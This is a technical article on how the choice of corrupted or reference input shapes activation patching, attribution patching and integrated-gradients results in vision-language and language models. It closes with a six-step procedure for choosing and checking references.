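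Blocking attention can also make a route look unimportant. In Qwen, preventing the last token from attending to the image tokens raised accuracy on natural recognition by 1.4 points, although patching between pairs of photographs had indicated that the model normally uses this route. The question tokens could supply the same information. Salazar and colleagues therefore distinguish what a model needs, which blocking attention tests, from what it uses, which patching between two real images is better suited to test.

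A run with blocked attention could also serve as the corrupted run in activation patching. But it could not be used to study the image encoder, and the same is true of noise added to the embeddings.

### Fifteen corruptions

Blacking out an image removes everything in it, while milder corruptions such as blur or fog leave the scene partly recognisable. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested 15 standard corruptions at the highest standard strength, including three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, low contrast and JPEG compression. On average, the corruptions lowered the accuracy of three small VLMs on multiple-choice questions about real scenes by 8 to 12 points.

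To find where this damage can be repaired, the researchers ran each model on a corrupted image and restored the clean output of one attention or MLP sublayer in the image encoder. They used 100 images per corruption. They report the normalised patching effect on the margin, which is the correct option's logit minus the average logit of the wrong options.

As a check, they also restored the output of a whole block, which always brought back the clean margin exactly. This confirms that the patching works as intended, but the check would succeed with any corruption, much as completeness holds for any baseline.

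Which sublayers mattered depended on the corruption. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, restoring the first MLP repaired most of the damage from blur and from digital corruptions such as low contrast, while restoring two groups of attention sublayers, one halfway through the encoder and one at its end, helped with corruptions in general. A study that used only blur would have overstated the first MLP's importance for other kinds of damage. In InternVL3-2B, the repairable damage was spread thinly over the middle of the encoder, and restoring an early sublayer alone worsened the effects of blur and similar corruptions.

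The conclusion that no single sublayer recovered more than about half of the lost margin held much more widely. The one exception was the last MLP in the third model, Ovis2-4B, which seemed to recover almost all of it. But this MLP supplies most of its block's output, so restoring it is close to restoring the whole block.

Piórczyński and colleagues separately tested whether mixing clean and corrupted activations puts a model out of distribution. They gradually moved all of Qwen's image tokens from their values under Gaussian noise to their clean values. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the shift and never fell below its starting point. This is reassuring for blends of whole images, at least for this model and corruption, but harm from restoring early sublayers in InternVL3 suggests that a single clean activation in a corrupted run can still do harm.

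### When the total effect is small

Brightness was the mildest of the 15 corruptions and lowered the three models' accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.0 points. Piórczyński and colleagues warn that their normalised effects are noisier for corruptions with such a small gap, because each effect is divided by the total effect, the difference between the clean and corrupted margins. Suppose the clean margin is 3.0, and the corrupted margin is 1.0 with low contrast and 2.9 with extra brightness. If a patch raises the margin by 0.1, its normalised effect is only 0.1/2 = 0.05 for contrast but 0.1/0.1 = 1 for brightness, which looks like a full repair.

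One example comes from the study's test of adjusting the average and spread of corrupted activations to match clean ones. In Ovis2-4B, this lowered accuracy under the brightness corruption by 0.1 points, about one question out of 765, which was 11% of the gap. Under zoom blur, a larger drop of 0.3 points was only 1% of the gap.

Averaging over images doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that on each of 99 images the total effect is 2 and a patch recovers 0.4, for a normalised effect of 0.2. On one more image, the total effect is only 0.01 and the patch moves the margin by 0.5, for a normalised effect of 50. The average of the 100 ratios is 0.70, although 99 of them are 0.2. Dividing the average patching effect by the average total effect instead gives 0.20. If a corruption slightly raises the margin on some images, their denominators are negative, so their scores also change sign.

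Salazar and colleagues deal with extreme ratios by clipping each score to the range from 0 to 1. This prevents a single image from dominating the average, but it also biases the average. If a patch has no real effect and two noisy scores are −0.6 and 0.6, their average is 0. Clipping changes the scores to 0 and 0.6, which raises the average to 0.3. Reporting the raw patching effect and the total effect alongside the ratio would let readers see when this might have happened.

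## What the reference image decides in both methods

### From patches to gradients

Exact activation patching takes a separate run of the model for every component, whichever corrupted image a researcher chooses. Testing the connections between components takes even more runs. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these runs with an estimate. Let z be a component's activation in the clean run, z′ its activation in the corrupted run, and F the output measure, such as the logit difference. If F changes roughly in a straight line between the two activations, overwriting z with z′ in the clean run lowers F by about

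$$(z - z') \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. Hanna and colleagues note that the formula is essentially the same as that of an older attribution method, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline. Here, the corrupted activation replaces the baseline.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which studies why language models overstate their confidence, calls the second input a "corrupted baseline input". It writes the plain version of the method as activation times gradient, which is the same formula with the corrupted activation z′ set to zero. A zero activation is much like a black baseline image.

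Attribution patching also inherits the problem of saturation. In the earlier one-input example, whose slope at 2 is zero, it would estimate that replacing 2 with 0 has no effect, although the output falls by 1. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over m blends of the clean input x and the corrupted input x′, as integrated gradients does:

$$(z - z') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial z}$$

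If z is one of the inputs, this is the summed form of integrated gradients. For an activation deeper in the network, the inputs move along a straight line but the activation may follow a curve. The scores for a whole layer then may not add up to the total effect, so completeness can no longer be used to check them.

On each of six text tasks in GPT-2 small, the averaged scores correlated more strongly with real patching effects than the plain estimate did, with correlations above 0.8. However, averaging did not consistently reduce the size of the errors, so the method is better for finding promising components than for measuring their effects.

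Hanna and colleagues needed only five blends, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. One explanation Hanna and colleagues give is that their clean and corrupted prompts were probably close together, unlike a photograph and a black image. If so, five may be too few for very different images, and Nikankin and colleagues also used five, with randomly chosen image pairs. Repeating the calculation with 50 blends would show whether the same components still rank highest.

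### Why shared activations score zero

A pixel with the same value in the photograph and the baseline scores zero under integrated gradients. The same holds for components in exact patching, with no approximation. Write F(x′; z) for the output on the corrupted input when the experimenter sets the component to z. The patching effect is

$$F(x'; z) - F(x'; z')$$

If z = z′, the two terms are equal and the effect is zero. This is true for any network and output measure, and it doesn't require a gradient. It is also true in the other direction, when the experimenter copies a corrupted activation into the clean run.

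Similar activations can also produce only small effects, unless the output is very sensitive to them. If the output changes by at most K for each unit of change in the activation, then

$$|\text{patching effect}| \le K\, \|z - z'\|$$

The two methods usually miss different things. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives no credit to the pixels of a whale's black back. Patching against a black image can still give credit to a component that processes this region, because the network mixes in information from the surrounding sea, so the component's activation can differ between the two runs. If the two images show a puppy and a goat, most pixels differ, but a component that responds to animals in general may have the same activation in both runs, and patching would then give it no credit.

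Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a text example of this in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but it misses components that register a political leader or the need to answer with a country.

They regard this selectivity as an advantage because the experimenter can choose what to vary. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", using an Italian translation as the corrupted prompt helps locate where the model represents the language, while using "The Louvre is in" helps locate where it recalls facts about the landmark.

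### Where patching and integrated gradients differ

The two-pixel detector, f = max(0, background − object), shows that the analogy has limits. Treat its two inputs as components and patch them one at a time. The clean image is the black whale on a white sea, (1, 0), with the background first. Each cell below gives the result for the background, then for the object:

| Reference | Gain from restoring one pixel in the corrupted run | Loss from corrupting one pixel in the clean run | Integrated gradients |
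|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Maximum distance (0, 1) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

For the three constant colours, patching in either direction gives the same scores as integrated gradients. This does not hold for the maximum-distance reference. Restoring the background gives (1, 1), a white whale on a white sea, and restoring the object gives (0, 0), a black whale on a black sea. The detector outputs 0 on both, so neither patch recovers any of the total effect of 1. Corrupting either pixel in the clean run produces the same two images, so each patch removes the whole output. The effects of single patches therefore add up to 0 when restoring and 2 when corrupting.

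Attribution patching has the same problem here. It gives each pixel a score of 1 using the gradient at the clean image and 0 using the gradient at the corrupted image. Averaging the two gradients gives 0.5, the same as integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues tried this two-gradient average on their six text tasks, and their five-step method clearly beat it on only one.

One can also average the exact effects of restoring and corrupting each component. With two components, the averages always add up to the total effect, but with three they may not. If a model outputs 1 when all three are clean and 0 otherwise, restoring any one gains 0 and corrupting any one loses 1, so the averages are 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. If the components are restored one after another, the gains add up to the total effect, but each gain can depend on the order. In this example, the last component restored produces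 the entire gain. Averaging over every order removes that dependence, but it is impractical for a large model.

Researchers call restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run "denoising" and inserting a corrupted activation in a clean run "noising", even when the corrupted input contains no noise. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B (an AND gate), restoring only one does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough (an OR gate), restoring one recovers the behaviour, while corrupting only one does nothing because the other still works.

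Real models contain approximate OR gates. When experimenters disable one attention head, a backup head may partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of the loss, so corrupting the original head would reveal only about 30% of its contribution. A VLM can have a similar redundancy if its image tokens and question tokens both carry an object's identity, as Salazar and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL.

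Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both directions to tell the gates apart. They label connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER, meaning that their effects add up. The labels are reliable only if the two searches are equally strict. Otherwise an additive connection can pass only one search and be mislabeled as AND or OR.

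These labels also depend on the reference. In the detector, the two pixels behave like an ADDER gate with the mid-grey reference and like an AND gate with the maximum-distance reference. A study that reports such a gate in a VLM should therefore report which pair of images it used.

### The references side by side

| Reference | What it removes | What it leaves shared | How natural it is | Question |
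|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour image | The whole scene | Pixels of that colour | Unlike a photograph | What does the scene add to a blank image of this colour? |
| Maximum-distance image | The original pixel values | Outlines | Similar to a harsh photographic negative | Why this image and not its opposite? |
| Blurred image | Fine detail | Layout and smooth regions | Like a photograph out of focus | What does the detail add to the layout? |
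| Gaussian noise added to the photograph | Fine detail first, then larger shapes | Large shapes, if the noise is weak | Like a grainy photograph, if the noise is weak | What does the noise hide? |
| Uniformly random pixels | The whole scene | Chance matches | Unlike a photograph, with strong fine texture | What does the scene add to random pixels? |
| Gaussian noise on image tokens | Content of the tokens, depending on the strength | Everything in the image encoder | Possibly vectors that no image produces | Which components can repair this damage? |
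| Unmatched real image | Whatever differs between two scenes | Whatever they happen to have in common | Natural | Why this output and not the one for another scene? |
| Matched image pair | Ideally one property | Most of the scene and general features | Natural, apart from editing flaws | Why "puppy" and not "goat"? |
| Scene without its object | The object | The background | Usually close to natural | What does the object add to its background? |
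| Same image with another prompt | The original question | The image, and its tokens if they come first | Natural | Why does the model answer this question differently? |
| Learned constant | One component's information about the input | Whatever is the same for every input in the dataset | Possibly unlike any real activation | How well can the model do without this information? |

The table shows a trade-off between how natural a reference image is and how much of the scene the comparison tests. A matched pair keeps the input familiar to the model by leaving most of the scene unchanged, but the comparison then can't test the unchanged parts. A black image removes far more, but the network may respond to the blackness itself. Picard and colleagues measured a similar trade-off among attribution baselines. It is an inference that the trade-off holds equally for corrupted images in VLMs, since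 the patching studies did not measure both properties across all these references.

Normalised patching effects can also hide how much a reference removes. In the detector, half blur and full blur both give each pixel a normalised effect of 0.5, but the total effect is 0.5 with half blur and 1 with full blur.

### Learned references

An alternative is to replace a component's activation directly, without a corrupted image. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists three common replacements: zero, the component's average activation, and its activation on another input. It cites the objection that zeros and averages are too far from activations the model can produce.

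Li and Janson (2024) take a different approach in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They let an optimiser find the constant that disturbs the model least. For a dataset D and a component A, they choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M_A(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and the loss measures how far apart the two predictions are. The component's importance is the loss at a*.

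Replacing an activation deletes information about the input, and it can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, putting an activation from a goat image into a run on a puppy image can make the model treat the puppy as a goat. A conflicting activation can also push later layers into states they never reached in training. Li and Janson want to measure the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

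They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than a*, the constant with the smallest expected loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of theirs, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

The comparison used GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros and 33.0% of the loss with the average activation. The ranking of components from optimal constants also agreed better with the ranking from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zeros and 0.825 for averages. This suggests that optimal constants can partly stand in for matched prompts when those are hard to build.

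Li and Janson also repeated the search for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a learned constant instead of adding Gaussian noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the peak with noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

The sharper peak is partly a result of the training, which set each component's constant to minimise the probability still missing after that component was restored. The low values in the middle are more informative, because the same training could not raise them.

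Learned constants don't remove the choice of reference, though, because they depend on the dataset. If a component has the same value on every input in D, the optimiser can use that value as a*, so the component gets an importance of zero. In the invented model that adds an animal component and a dog component, a dataset of puppies and goats would hide the animal component, as the matched pair did.

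The proportions of the dataset matter too. Suppose a model outputs 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", one component supplies this value, and the loss is the squared difference from the normal output. If a fraction p of the inputs have the answer "yes", the best constant is the average output, 2p − 1, and the remaining loss is

$$1 - (2p - 1)^2 = 4p(1 - p)$$

With equal numbers of "yes" and "no", the component's importance is 1. With 90% "yes", it falls to 0.36, although the model has not changed. Attribution with training images as baselines is sensitive to the mix of classes in the same way.

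Researchers also have to choose a loss for training the constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, starts from the average activation and trains the constant for up to 1,000 steps. It minimises the error on the task's text, whereas Li and Janson minimise the distance from the model's own predictions. A component that causes mistakes would look harmful with *MIB*'s loss and important with Li and Janson's.

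In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank components without any corrupted input. They compute how the task's loss responds to changes in the model's weights, average these gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, and look for directions that stay consistent across prompts. On 12 tasks in two small language models, they report results comparable to or better than gradient-based patching. But their method still needs a set of paraphrases and a measure of the right answer. Their main evaluation also still needs a corrupted input as a reference, because it tests the ranking by replacing the top-ranked components' activations with corrupted ones.

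### A procedure for choosing a reference

These results suggest six steps for a patching experiment on a VLM. Most of the evidence comes from text, so even a tested step may need checking on images.

1. State the contrast and the direction of patching. For example, "which components, when restored, move the answer from 'goat' to 'puppy'?" is more precise than "which components recognise a puppy?" Experiments have tested whether the contrast matters, since changing the prompt and changing the image selected heads with nearly opposite roles in three of five VLMs. Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes when exploring and a wider range of changes when confirming a circuit. For images, that advice is an inference.

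2. Confirm that the total effect is large, and report it in its original units. This step has been tested in part, because weak noise left Meng and colleagues with runs too similar to locate anything. It also helps to report both outputs. In Hanna and colleagues' name task, the logit difference fell from 3.80 to 0.03, so the corrupted prompt left the model undecided. In their task about capitals, it went from 6.12 to −6.72, so the model strongly preferred the other answer. No experiment here establishes a minimum total effect that would suit every VLM.

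3. List what the two images share. The proof above guarantees that identical activations score zero, but using it as a routine check is an inference. Two forward passes are enough to measure how much each activation differs between the runs. Components with almost no difference belong in a separate list, because a low score says little about how much the model relies on them.

4. Check that the model's internal activations look normal. Zhang and Nanda tested this on text by comparing attention patterns, which noise disrupted and word replacement preserved. The equivalent for a VLM would be to compare the corrupted run with runs on ordinary photographs, which is an inference.

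The patched run needs a check too, because a patch that only damages the model can seem helpful. Suppose the corrupted run gives "puppy" a logit of 0 and "goat" a logit of 4, and a patch lowers "goat" to 1. The logit difference rises by 3, although the logit for "puppy" hasn't changed. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also looking at the logits of the individual answers.

5. Average the effects over several references of the same kind, such as several goats or several draws of noise. Attribution studies have tested averaging over baselines, with mixed results, and Meng and colleagues averaged over ten draws of noise. Whether averaging over matched images makes component rankings more reliable is an inference. The individual scores should stay available, because positive and negative effects can cancel. If the total effect is sometimes small, dividing the average patching effect by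 the average total effect is safer than averaging the ratios.

6. Repeat the experiment with a second kind of reference and report how well the rankings agree. Comparisons of noise with word replacement have tested whether rankings can change, and they do. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives an extreme example from a Llama model. Changing how the study combined scores across examples, and replacing average activations with those from a corrupted prompt, reduced the overlap with the study's median circuit to 0.086, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Both settings changed together, so the reference may account for only part of the drop.

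For the last step, one measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If d_i is the difference between a component's two ranks and no components are tied, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used this measure to compare the components a small language model uses for 64 kinds of addition problem. Treating correlations of at least 0.6 as a match sorted the problems into about five groups. Sun compared problems rather than references, so applying the measure to corrupted images is an inference. The 0.6 cutoff is not an established threshold for agreement between corrupted images.

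A high correlation can also hide a disagreement about the components that matter most. Suppose a model has 100 components, and a second reference swaps the top five with the next five, keeping the order within each group. The correlation is still above 0.99, but the two top-five lists share no components. Hanna and colleagues found a similar problem. Plain attribution patching agreed better with exact patching over all connections, but the averaged version agreed better on the few that ranked highest. The overlap of the top components is therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation.

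Low agreement between the rankings from two reference images is a warning sign only if both images are used to answer the same question. If the contrast is "puppy" against "goat", an image edited to show a goat and a photograph of a goat should give similar rankings. A goat image and an image of empty grass may give different rankings, because only the grass image removes the animal.
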